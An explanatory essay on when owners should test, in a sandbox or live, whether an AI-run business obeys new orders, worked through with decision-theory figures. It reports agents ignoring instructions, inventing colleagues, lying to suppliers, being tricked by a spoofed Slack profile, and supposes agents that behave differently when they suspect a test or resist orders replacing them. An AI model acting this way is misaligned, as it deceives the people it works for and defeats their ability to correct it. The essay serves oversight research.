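# When a live test of whether an AI-run organization obeys new orders is worth its risk

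## Testing whether an AI-run organization obeys a change of orders

An AI-run organization is a firm, a public agency or a unit inside one in which AI agents make and carry out most of the operating decisions. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can send emails, place orders, pay invoices and keep notes for its own later use. The organization's principals (the owners, a board, a minister) have the right to direct it. A redirection is an order from the principals to stop, reverse or change what the organization is doing. A redirection probe is a redirection they give to learn whether the organization obeys.

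The principals can run the probe in a sandbox or live. A sandboxed probe uses a copy of the organization, or a simulated environment that its builders intend to have no outside effects. A live probe uses the working organization, with real money, systems and counterparties, so it can do damage. The sandbox is safer, but the organization may behave differently there than in the business. In both cases the principals want true compliance, which means that the organization's agents obey a redirection that matters, whether or not they think it is a test. The definition includes that last condition because of evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that someone is testing it. Agents that obey only when they suspect a test would disobey in the business even though they had passed in the sandbox.

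### How far such organizations exist

A few AI-run organizations exist in late 2026. The best-described ones are small, lose money and belong to a single company, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies AI agents by having them run real businesses. Its shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and dealings with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

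In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona set up the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). It also ordered 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. By May, less than $5,000 of the café's budget of more than $21,000 remained, though much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs.

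Accounts differ on how much these agents decide. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, speaks of zero human "decision-makers" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). A journalist who visited the store had the impression that humans rubber-stamp anything Luna decides (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks "the Board" when it reaches the limits of its tools or is unsure of strategy. An agent's account of its own autonomy is weak evidence, and the journalist saw the store for only one afternoon.

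The dispute matters for testing because the owners depend on the agents to obey new orders when no person approves each payment. If someone does, the owners can enforce the orders through that person, whatever the agents do. Andon Labs expects organizations without such approval to become more common. On its Y Combinator profile page, *Andon Labs*, it calls the safety that comes from humans in the loop "a mirage".

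There are signs of larger ventures, but the evidence is thinner. *AI Agents Build Biotech Labs as Start-Ups Shrink to Single Operators*, an item on the news aggregator Head Topics, describes an agent that manages about $500,000 to build and equip a laboratory. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its own businesses. Pion gives agents email, telephone, banking and a browser so that other people can hand a company over to them. But *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a simulated company, still treats a real company that runs itself as a future goal.

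### A wholesaler and one of its suppliers

In a hypothetical wholesaler, AI agents run the buying, pricing and payments. The owners gave them a profit target and seldom interfere. To test whether the firm would change course if told to, the owners consider ordering it to stop buying from one supplier for a week, though they have no quarrel with that supplier. They could instead run the test in a sandbox, giving the same order to a copy of the agents that deals with simulated suppliers.

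Even with an order this simple, the owners need to settle in advance what counts as obeying it. Otherwise they will have to decide what they meant after seeing the result. Agents that place a double order the evening before the pause begins, or buy the supplier's goods through a reseller, follow the wording of the order but defeat its purpose. Deliveries already on the road are harder to judge, because an honest agent might accept them or turn them back.

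They also have to decide which agent's obedience they are measuring. Lichtenberg describes Andon Labs' businesses as systems where a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. The owners of a wholesaler built that way care about what reaches the supplier, but the lead agent might accept the order at once while the procurement agent keeps working from last week's list.

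### Why everyday obedience proves little

Suppose the wholesaler's agents have followed every instruction for a year. They switched to the new invoice form, stocked more of whatever the owners asked for and tried a cheaper haulier. This good record is little evidence of how they would respond to the supplier order, because each of those instructions fitted the profit target or barely reduced profit. An organization that obeys its owners would have followed them, but so would one that pursues its target and takes orders only when they are convenient. The owners therefore cannot tell from the year's record which kind they have.

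The supplier order is different because it is unwelcome, in the sense that it conflicts with the target and with plans already under way. The supplier will also soon write to ask what has gone wrong. The two kinds of organization should respond to this order differently.

Everyday obedience shows that instructions reach the agents and that the agents understand them. But the little evidence there is suggests that an organization can disobey easy orders without resisting drastic ones. This evidence is a by-product of works about how agents run businesses and how they misbehave. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions. The agents regularly gave discounts after explicit instructions not to, apparently because customers asked, yet Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown. The report gives no count of shutdown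 orders, so the second finding may rest on few occasions. The models also date from the middle of 2025. Petersson has since said that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", a remark from an interview that Barmann (2026) repeats in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. If he is right, orders that conflict with a target may meet more resistance than they did in 2025.

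An AI-run organization can also disobey without meaning to, because its agents forget the order. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a shop worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had written a staff handbook months before, but the handbook had dropped out of its memory, and Barmann reports that it acted only after the humans behind the project reminded it. Mona's repeat orders at the café seem to have a similar cause. An Andon Labs employee told the Associated Press that the agent forgets old purchases once they fall outside its context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. The wholesaler's agents might stop buying on Monday as ordered, then forget the order and start again on Thursday, and owners who checked only on the first afternoon would record a success.

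Refusals can also mislead. Before a conference in June 2026, a Fortune journalist trying out Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Vendo refused, but the journalist was not one of its principals, and an agent that shuts down whenever a stranger asks is a liability. Vendo was also clearly right to reject a forged letter on hotel letterhead. A test of whether an agent obeys new orders therefore has to come from its real principals, through the channel they would normally use. Otherwise, a refusal may show only that the agent is careful about whom it obeys.

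The owners also cannot rely on asking an agent whether it would obey new orders. When Petersson asked one vending-machine agent who made sure that prices were fair, it invented a pricing team. He pressed it, and it supplied four names. An agent that makes up colleagues to satisfy a questioner could just as easily give false assurances that it would obey.

If the owners never test an unwelcome order, they will first give one when they have no choice, perhaps because the supplier's goods turn out to be contaminated or the supplier turns out to be a fraud. Disobedience would do the most harm then, and the owners would have only hours to find another way. They would also be untested themselves, and may not know which agent holds the standing purchase orders or whether anyone left in the firm can buy stock by hand.

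This is a good reason to test at some point, but it does not show that the test has to be live. It is also a weaker reason when the owners have a crude but dependable remedy, such as having their bank block all payments with one phone call. Such owners lose less from disobedience, so they gain less from discovering it early.

### From a simulated copy to a full live order

The least realistic test uses a simulated copy of the organization. Engineers duplicate the agents with their instructions and memory, connect them to software that plays the suppliers, customers and bank, and give the order. Unlike in a live test, they can run the same week twice, once with the order and once without. Zeng and colleagues' simulator, built for business decisions in general, saves the state of the firm so that researchers can replay one situation under different choices. The weak point is the simulated world,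 where a supplier that never complains or offers a discount to win back the account makes the order easy to obey. Zeng and colleagues also warn of "simulator overfitting", in which agents learn regularities that hold only in the simulator. The test puts only computing costs and staff time at risk, provided the copy has no access to real systems, such as through a working password left in it.

Replaying past records tests the agents on real material. The owners reset the agents to a past week, feed them the actual emails, prices and stock figures up to that date, and insert the new order. Once the agents act, the later records no longer fit, because archives, as Zeng and colleagues point out, contain only what happened and cannot show how things would have gone otherwise. If the agents stop buying, for example, the supplier's lorries still arrive in the records. Replay can therefore show the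 first response to an order but little of the week that follows. It endangers no current business, but it puts confidential records into a test system, where they may leak.

In a shadow run, the agents see real inputs as they come in, but the system records their actions instead of carrying them out. The wholesaler would keep buying as usual while a second set of agents, with the same stock figures and supplier emails, receives the order to stop. Petersson has urged large companies to build such a "shadow copy" of themselves and let an AI run it in parallel. He wanted to find out how close the AI is to replacing the company's staff, but the same setup could be used for a redirection probe. A shadow run drifts from reality more slowly than replay does, but it still drifts because the agents' emails are never sent and suppliers can't reply to them. It exposes current confidential data, and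 also the live business if the system fails to block an action.

A small live probe involves real counterparties. The owners might, for example, stop purchases of one product line for a day. They can cap the loss, and few outsiders will notice. But shrinking the order also makes it less unwelcome. Stopping one line for one day barely affects the profit target, so the owners are again measuring everyday obedience. It may be better to keep the order unwelcome and limit the damage at another point. Andon Labs did something like this with its vending machines, where a human had to complete every purchase. Pranksters who copied an employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, which exposed the failure, but nobody placed the order.

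The full live probe stops all purchases from the supplier for the whole week. Even if the agents obey, the supplier loses a week of sales, some customers go without goods, and a contract may impose a penalty. If the agents disobey, they may buy the same goods at a worse price through an intermediary, or send the supplier a false explanation to preserve the relationship. The Associated Press reports that in an earlier vending-machine test, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage.

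A more realistic test is not better for every purpose. Owners can test a live organization only with orders they are willing to see carried out. They can order a simulated copy to close the business permanently and learn something from its response, but they cannot test the real firm this way.

### What the choice depends on

Whether the wholesaler's owners should go beyond the sandbox depends on four quantities. One is how much evidence a test gives about true compliance, which depends on how differently an obedient and a disobedient organization would behave in it. Another is the hazard, the expected damage that the test causes to the principals and to others. Damage that is hard to undo, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, counts for much more than a late delivery that can soon be put right.

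The exposure of third parties, meaning people and organizations outside the test who bear some of its risk, needs separate attention even though the hazard includes their losses. Unlike the owners, the supplier did not choose to run the test and will not get to use its result. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer of Mona's café got food poisoning. That question matters more when the harm results from an order the owners gave only to see what would happen.

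The last quantity is how much less the owners learn each time they repeat the test. After three unexplained one-week pauses, agents that keep notes have reason to treat the fourth as a drill, and their obedience is then weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real emergency.

Decision theory puts these quantities on a common scale. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better the principals would do on average if they knew the truth before deciding, and no test can be worth more than that. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is how much better they would do on average after seeing the result of a particular, imperfect test. If they would go on as before whatever the result, the EVSI is zero, however realistic the test. The net value of a test is its EVSI minus its hazard and running cost. A positive net value is not enough to justify a live test, because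 the sandboxed version may have a higher one.

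## Calculating what a probe is worth

Suppose the wholesaler's owners can either carry on with the organization as it is or restructure it, say by putting a human buyer in charge of all purchases. The figures from here on are invented to illustrate the calculation. The owners think there is a 10% chance that the organization would disobey an unwelcome order. Carrying on costs nothing extra if the organization is obedient, but an average of $1,000,000 if it is disobedient, because it will eventually ignore the owners in an emergency. Restructuring costs $150,000 and removes any danger.

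If the owners cannot test, they should carry on, because their expected loss is 10% of $1,000,000, or $100,000, which is less than the price of restructuring. The two options break even when the chance of disobedience is 15%, so a test can help only if it raises the owners' estimate from 10% to above 15%.

### Perfect information

In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard, an engineer at Stanford, imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before the decision. He asked how much better the decision-maker would then do on average. That improvement is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and Howard noted that no real experiment about the same quantity can be worth more.

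For the wholesaler, the clairvoyant would report obedience nine times in ten, and the owners would carry on at no cost. One time in ten, the clairvoyant would report disobedience, and the owners would restructure for $150,000. Their average cost would be $15,000 instead of $100,000, so the EVPI is $85,000. The owners can therefore reject a test with an expected damage of $90,000 without asking how accurate it is.

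Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its cheapest rival will bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because the company can act on it by bidding just below the rival or staying out. So how unsure people are about something is a poor guide to how much finding out is worth. Owners who cannot restructure their firm would gain nothing from even a perfect test of its obedience, because they could not act on the result.

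### Imperfect tests

Real tests make mistakes. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out how to value such a test before running it. For each result the test might give, the decision-maker works out what to believe after seeing it, finds the best action given that belief, and notes the expected payoff. The value of the test is the average of these payoffs, weighted by how likely each result is:

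value of test e = average over results z of [ highest, over actions a, of the expected payoff u(e, z, a, θ) given z ]

Here θ is the true state, which in the example is obedience or disobedience. Ignoring the costs of testing for now, the EVSI is the expected payoff with the test minus the expected payoff of the best action without it.

Suppose the sandboxed probe catches a disobedient organization 40% of the time and wrongly fails an obedient one 5% of the time. Among 1,000 wholesalers like this one, 40 of the 100 disobedient firms fail, and so do 45 of the 900 obedient ones. A firm that fails therefore has a 47% chance of being disobedient (40 out of 85), far above the 15% line, so its owners should restructure. A firm that passes has a 6.6% chance (60 out of 915), so its owners should carry on. Averaged over all 1,000 firms, the restructurings cost $12,750 per firm and the 60 missed cases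 cost $60,000, for a total of $72,750. The owners would expect to lose $100,000 without a test, so the sandbox's EVSI is the difference, $27,250.

The live probe catches disobedience 90% of the time and has the same 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 firms, 135 fail the probe and only 10 disobedient ones pass. Restructuring costs an average of $20,250 per firm and missed disobedience costs $10,000, which gives an EVSI of $69,750.

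The formula implies the central rule that a test has value only if some result would change a decision. Even a good test can fail to meet this condition. If the owners had put the chance of disobedience at 2%, a failure in the sandbox would raise it only to 14%, still below the threshold for restructuring, so they would carry on whatever the result. If they had started at 25%, a pass would lower it only to 17%, still above the threshold, so they would restructure either way.

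EVSI is an average, so a single test can still leave the owners worse off. In a 1967 sequel, also in the collection, Howard calculated how often knowing the cost of the work would help his bidder. It made no difference to profit in 19 of 32 cases and reduced profit in 7. Testing the wholesaler can also lose money if it raises a false alarm, because the owners then pay $150,000 to fix an organization that had nothing wrong with it.

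### Subtracting the damage

A live probe of a disobedient organization does $300,000 of damage on average, and a probe of an obedient one does $10,000, mostly in lost sales. The hazard is 10% of $300,000 plus 90% of $10,000, or $39,000. The example assumes that sandboxed tests do no damage, which is optimistic because some sandboxed tests of AI agents have reached real systems.

Before running costs, the net value (EVSI minus hazard) is $30,750 for the live probe and $27,250 for the sandbox. The live probe is worth only $3,500 more, and its $39,000 hazard is an expected loss that includes a one-in-ten chance of losing about $300,000. The calculation also counts a dollar lost by the supplier the same as a dollar lost by the owners, which favors the owners, who chose the test.

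In Raiffa and Schlaifer's formula, the payoff depends on the test as well as the action, so the theory can already account for a test's hazard. Subtracting the hazard separately works here because the damage just adds to the other costs. If a live probe could drive the supplier out of business, it would change what the owners can do afterwards, and they would need the full formula.

The owners can do better by combining the two tests. They run the sandbox first, restructure the organization if it fails, and run the live probe only if it passes.

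| | No test | Sandbox only | Live only | Sandbox, then live after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of restructuring | $0 | $12,750 | $20,250 | $27,263 |
| Expected loss from missed disobedience | $100,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| EVSI | – | $27,250 | $69,750 | $66,738 |
| Hazard | $0 | $0 | $39,000 | $26,550 |
| Net value | $0 | $27,250 | $30,750 | $40,188 |

The combination nets about $40,200. Its EVSI is slightly lower than that of the live probe alone, because nothing corrects a false alarm in the sandbox. But it keeps 40 of every 100 disobedient organizations out of the live test, where they would have done the most damage.

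This result assumes that the two tests err independently, so that a disobedient organization that passes the sandbox is just as likely to pass the live probe as one that fails the sandbox. That is doubtful, because agents that are good at spotting tests may pass both. In the worst case, every disobedient organization that would pass the live probe also passes the sandbox, and the net value falls to about $36,800, which is still more than that of either test alone.

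It would matter more if the more cunning organizations also did more damage. Suppose the disobedient organizations that pass the sandbox do all the harm, averaging $500,000 in a live probe, while the others do none. The average over all disobedient organizations is still $300,000, but the sandbox no longer removes any of the dangerous ones, and running it before the live probe nets only about $28,200. The owners would then do better to run the live probe alone.

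### When suspicion is too high to test

The live probe's value depends heavily on how suspicious the owners are initially. Let p be the chance of disobedience. If the owners act on the live result, restructuring and missed disobedience cost $7,500 + $227,500p on average. Damage from the probe adds $10,000 + $290,000p, for a total of $17,500 + $517,500p.

When p is below 15%, the alternative to a live probe is to carry on, at an expected cost of $1,000,000p, and the probe is cheaper if p exceeds about 3.6%. When p is above 15%, the alternative is to restructure at once for $150,000, and the probe is cheaper if p is below about 25.6%. The probe is worth most, almost $55,000, when p is 15%, where carrying on and restructuring have the same expected cost.

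The lower limit exists because, when disobedience is very unlikely, the owners pay for lost sales and false alarms and seldom find anything. The upper limit exists because the probe is most likely to set off the $300,000 of damage when the owners already distrust the organization. This is counterintuitive, since that is also when they most want to test. At 25.6%, the expected damage is about $84,000. The owners would be paying that for information they don't need, since restructuring straight away removes the danger for a known price. If live probes did no damage, testing would pay from about 1% to 63%.

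This argument assumes that restructuring is safe. Agents that would defy an order about one supplier may also defy an order that replaces them. If so, restructuring is also hazardous, and the case for skipping the test is weaker. Owners can more safely rely on the upper limit if they can cut off the agents' access to the bank even if the agents don't cooperate.

The same band applies after a sandboxed probe, as long as the two probes' errors are independent. Owners update their estimate and run the live probe only if the new estimate lies between 3.6% and 25.6%. An owner who starts at 30% should not run the live probe first, but a pass in the sandbox lowers the estimate to about 21%, which makes the live probe worth running. For an owner who starts at 3%, a pass leaves the estimate too low to justify a live probe, while a failure raises it to about 20%, and a live probe can then confirm the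 failure before the owner spends $150,000.

### Is a sandbox just a noisier live probe?

People often describe the sandbox as a blurred version of the live test. In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell gave this idea an exact meaning. One experiment is at least as informative as another if anyone could reproduce the second one's results by adding random errors to the first one's, where the errors do not depend on the true state. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their beliefs and stakes, would do at least as well with the first experiment, provided that running either one has no downside.

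The wholesaler's sandbox passes this test. Suppose an assistant sees the live result and reports a failure 44% of the time when the organization failed the live test and 3% of the time when it passed. These reports would catch 40% of disobedient organizations and raise false alarms for 5% of obedient ones, the same rates as the sandbox. So no owner, whatever their beliefs or stakes, could prefer the sandbox for its information, only for being cheap and harmless.

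That would change if the sandbox raised fewer false alarms. A disobedient organization is 18 times as likely to fail the live probe as an obedient one (90% against 5%), and adding noise to the results can only weaken that ratio. A sandbox that catches 40% of disobedient organizations with a 1% false alarm rate has a ratio of 40, so its results couldn't be reproduced by adding noise to the live ones. Neither test would then be better for everyone. At a 1% chance of disobedience, the EVSI is about $1,900 for such a sandbox and about $200 for the live probe, before counting any damage.

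This is plausible. An obedient organization can fail a live probe for innocent reasons, such as a lorry already on the road or a supplier's clerk who repeats last week's order. Engineers can keep such accidents out of a sandbox. They can also order a copy to close for good. The results of a one-week pause would not reveal how the agents respond to that order, and adding noise to those results would not help.

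A more realistic sandbox is not always more useful. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a language-model agent gained from experimenting in a simulated copy of a market. The agent had to choose between two ways of containing a crash: forcing indebted investors to sell early or posting a standing offer to buy. In one condition, it could first try both in a laboratory version of the market. The simulator then ran both choices on a separate version, so the researchers knew exactly how much the agent lost by choosing badly. Over 24 simulated markets, access to the laboratory cut the average loss from 8.9 to 3.8 units, though the cut could plausibly be as small as 1 or as large as 9.5. A laboratory that also copied how traders change their strategies showed no clear advantage over a simpler one.

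The study is one of few to measure the value of sample information directly, but its results for two other models tested the same way are incomplete. The laboratory and the market where results counted were both simulations built from the same code, and Lu and colleagues did not subtract the cost of experimenting. The result supports judging a sandbox by the decisions it improves, but it does not show how closely the owners' sandbox resembles the wholesaler's business.

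### Free information and a subject that notices

A well-known theorem shows that free information cannot hurt. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits it to L. J. Savage in 1954 and I. J. Good in 1967. People usually cite Good's version. Graves extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, as when the owners think, but are not sure, that they saw a forbidden purchase go out.

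In the philosophy blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz goes through the proof. Someone who decides without information must pick the one action with the best average payoff across all possible answers, while someone who waits for the answer can pick the best action for each. The expected payoff from waiting is the average of those best payoffs, which is never lower than the best average payoff from a single action, so waiting is never worse. The wholesaler's sandbox, for example, lowers the expected cost from $100,000 to $72,750.

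The proof depends on conditions that a probe can break. The information must be free, and a live probe with a $39,000 hazard is not. The decision-maker must revise beliefs correctly and then choose the best action, so the proof doesn't cover owners who would ignore a bad result. Learning the answer must not change what the actions are worth, and choosing to look must not change the relevant facts. These last two conditions are reasonable for a lone decision-maker checking the weather, but much less safe to assume when the subject is an organization that can notice the check and react to it.

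In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, reading a plot summary helps someone make a better-informed choice of crime novel but spoils the novel. A probe can similarly reduce an organization's value to its owners, even if the organization passes, because agents who realize that an order was only a test may take later orders less seriously. In the example, a loss of about $36,000 in the value of an organization that has passed would cancel the live probe's net value.

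In another counterexample, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes. If she expected the chooser to look out of the window, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box. The chooser thinks both predictions are equally likely. Schwarz assumes a version of decision theory that counts only what a choice causes. A chooser who doesn't look takes the white box and expects $1. A chooser who looks becomes convinced that the predictor expected it and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average at the original odds. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, so the loss comes entirely from the act of looking.

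Agents that handle their owners' email could be in the predictor's position, because they might read that a probe is coming and tidy up the standing orders beforehand. The owners would then learn how the organization behaves when it expects a test, and they might restructure less readily than they should. Testing could also help the owners, if agents obey more often because they can never rule out a test. Good's theorem covers neither case, so the owners have to add such reactions to the calculation themselves, as changes in the payoffs or in the rates at which the test catches disobedience.

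### A funding rule for AI pilots

The closest published work to this calculation is Srivastava (2026), *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, which covers whether companies should pay for trials of AI systems. It uses EVPI as the upper limit on what any trial can be worth and EVSI as the value of the particular trial on offer. Under its rules, a company should not fund a trial that costs more than its EVSI unless the trial has another stated purpose. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all its business cases are synthetic. The 279 software tests it reports show that the rules run as designed, but not that they would serve a real company well.

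In one case, an AI agent would issue refunds to customers on its own, up to a limit. A live trial would cost $200,000, but even perfect information about whether to expand the system is worth only $88,629, so the framework rules out the trial in favor of a $15,000 shadow run. Srivastava gives this run an EVSI of zero on the question of the system's value, because the agent pays no refunds and no savings can be observed. But the run does reveal the agent's error rate, which could help decide whether a later live trial with human approval is safe enough to allow.

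This fits the rule that a test has value only if it can change a decision, provided the owners specify which decision. The wholesaler's owners might learn nothing from a shadow run about whether suppliers would tempt the agents back, yet still learn that a live probe is too dangerous. That information is worth money, though Srivastava does not calculate how much. In another synthetic case, a trial has an EVSI of $335,104 on paper, but it cannot change the decision because the company's own risk policy forbids the planned expansion whatever the trial finds. Under the framework, the company should therefore redesign the plan before paying for any trial.

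Srivastava's framework is stricter about safeguards. It credits a safeguard only with what it has demonstrably stopped in live operation at the proposed scale, or with results from a smaller scale if there is an explicit and tested argument that they carry over. In an example with refunds, the expected losses at 300 refunds a day stay within what the company tolerates even without a safeguard. At 1,644 a day, the safeguard would have to stop 75% of the bad refunds, but the human reviewers, who can check 600 a day, would stop about 31%. A successful small trial is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers could cope after expansion. Similarly, a wholesaler that survives a one-day pause on one product line has not shown that its stand-in buyer could take over the whole supply.

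But giving sandbox evidence no credit is a policy choice, not a requirement of the probability calculation. In the wholesaler's case, a sandbox pass properly lowers the chance of disobedience from 10% to 6.6%. The policy also becomes unaffordable if owners apply it to obedience itself. Srivastava calculates that 29 planted attacks, all stopped, are needed to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard stops at least 90% of them. Planted refund requests are cheap, but 29 live redirection probes would cost $290,000 in lost sales even if the organization obeyed every one. That is more than three times the EVPI of $85,000, and the agents would surely have recognized the routine by the end.

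### What if the inputs are guesses?

One objection is that the owners don't know the chance of disobedience, or how often either test catches it, so a precise calculation would be no better than a guess. Raiffa and Schlaifer concede much of this. They note that after a large sample, people who started with different beliefs often reach the same decision. But when a test can be run only once, or each round is costly, whether to test at all "must always depend critically on the prior distribution", meaning the beliefs held beforehand. They conclude that the decision-maker has a duty to state those beliefs as carefully as possible.

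A clean record does not settle how likely an organization is to disobey. Suppose it has obeyed all 98 comparable orders so far. Someone who initially considered every rate of disobedience equally likely would now expect it to disobey 1% of the time. Someone who was initially almost certain that organizations either always or never disobey would expect about 0.01%, a hundredth of that, from the same record.

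So it helps to know how wrong a guess has to be before the decision changes. The table changes one input at a time, in one direction, and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Assumed | Sandbox alone beats live alone if it is | Live probe not worth adding after a sandbox pass if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disobedience | 10% | below 7.4% | below 5.6% |
| Loss from carrying on with a disobedient organization | $1,000,000 | below $930,000 | below $760,000 |
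| Cost of restructuring | $150,000 | above $220,000 | above $284,000 |
| Disobedience caught by the sandbox | 40% | above 44% | above 68% |
| Disobedience caught by the live probe | 90% | below 86% | below 65% |
| False alarms in the live probe | 5% | above 7.6% | above 15% |
| Live damage if disobedient | $300,000 | above $335,000 | above $516,000 |
| Live damage if obedient | $10,000 | above $13,900 | above $25,100 |

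The choice between the sandbox alone and the live probe alone is close to a toss-up. It reverses if lost sales in the likely case are $4,000 higher, or if the sandbox catches 44% instead of 40%. That margin is too small to justify a live probe. The case for adding a live probe after a sandbox pass is less sensitive to error, since most single inputs would have to be wrong by 40% or more to overturn it. Several moderate errors together can still overturn it. For example, if the chance of disobedience is 7% and the loss is $850,000, the live probe is no longer worth adding.

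The owners can narrow some of these guesses before they risk anything. A contractor can quote a price for restructuring, and supply contracts and sales records show roughly what a week's pause would cost if everyone obeys. To estimate the sandbox's catch rate, the owners could secretly instruct some copies of the agents to disobey and count how many the test exposes, though planted disobedience may be easier to detect than real disobedience. This estimate is worth the effort because, in this example, a sandbox that catches more than about two-thirds of disobedient organizations makes the live probe unnecessary. The chance of disobedience and the damage a disobedient organization would do in a live probe are harder to estimate, so for these the owners have to rely largely on evidence from other AI systems.

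## Irreversible damage and harm to third parties

The $300,000 of damage from a live probe of a disobedient wholesaler is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. The agents might run up $300,000 of extra costs every time, which the firm could earn back. Or they might do no harm nine times in ten and $3,000,000 of harm the tenth time, enough to close the firm. Closure would also end the owners' chance to restructure, change suppliers or test again. An average of the immediate losses leaves out the value of those options, and it doesn't show who bears the losses.

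### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much it is worth undeveloped. A landowner who preserves the area this year can still build next year if the wilderness turns out to be worth little, but one who builds this year can't undo the development if it turns out to be worth a lot. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, even for people who don't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD, in a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, stresses that uncertainty and irreversibility produce this value only if there is also a chance to learn something by waiting.

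The owners can postpone a live probe but cannot undo it. For irreversible investments, Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that an investor should commit only when the loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

Suppose the engineers expect to raise the sandbox's detection rate from 40% to 70% within a quarter, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Out of 1,000 wholesalers, 70 disobedient and 45 obedient ones would then fail the sandbox test. Averaged over all 1,000 firms, restructuring would cost $17,250 and the 30 missed cases would cost $30,000, so the sandbox's EVSI would be $52,750. The best plan available today, a sandboxed probe followed by a live probe after a pass, nets about $40,200. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs less than about $12,600. The owners would also no longer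 need the live probe, because a pass in the better sandbox would lower the chance of disobedience to 3.4%, just under the 3.6% at which a live probe becomes worthwhile.

Delay is costly mainly because a real emergency may come during the quarter. The delay matters only for the 7% of firms that are disobedient and that the better sandbox would have caught, since the other disobedient firms lose the $1,000,000 anyway. If the chance of an emergency in the quarter is 10%, the delay costs $7,000 on average, and the owners should wait. If the chance is above about 18%, they should test now. They should also discount the engineers' promise of an upgrade. If it is only 50% likely to arrive, waiting is worth half as much, about $6,300, because without the upgrade the owners would run today's plan a quarter late.

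Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the option value of avoiding an irreversible development cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. A similar limit applies to how much a delay can be worth to the wholesaler. Perfect knowledge of the organization's obedience is worth $85,000 and today's plan nets $40,200, so even a flawless sandbox would justify a delay costing at most $44,800.

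These results hold most clearly when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need changing when people can choose how much to develop, and owners can likewise choose a shorter or narrower test. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept a worse period now for a better one later. Owners who could not survive one bad quarter might be that unwilling.

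### What becomes irreversible while the owners wait

The argument for waiting depends on the organization staying as it is. But during the quarter, customers may connect their ordering systems to the wholesaler's agents, and the last employee who knows how to buy stock by hand may leave. Thousands of people may come to depend on an AI-run public agency for payments. An organization may also gain power by controlling more of the firm's money or by becoming the only party that understands the firm's contracts. Each of these changes makes it harder for the principals to take back control, and some are as irreversible as a supplier's bankruptcy.

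The OECD notes that costs, as well as benefits, can be irreversible, as when money is spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes removes the chance to act. Neither source is about AI-run organizations, and nobody seems to have measured how fast such organizations gain power or dependants.

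If the cost of restructuring rose from $150,000 to more than about $259,000 during the quarter, the wholesaler's owners would no longer gain by waiting, even if waiting had no other drawback. A rise of over 70% in three months is unlikely for an established wholesaler, but more plausible for a new venture that is signing up customers every week or an agency about to dismiss its remaining caseworkers.

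The owners could slow the change by keeping a human buyer on the payroll, but if that costs more than $12,600 for the quarter, it uses up the whole gain from waiting. Deciding one quarter at a time is also risky. A better sandbox may always be three months away, so each delay looks worthwhile while restructuring becomes steadily harder. Setting a deadline for the test at the start, when restructuring is still affordable, protects the owners against this.

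### What makes a probe reversible

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time runs one way, "any loss is, in a sense, irreversible". The forum post on option value treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the effects would fade on their own and how much people could undo them. On that view, the owners can make a live test more reversible, though never perfectly so.

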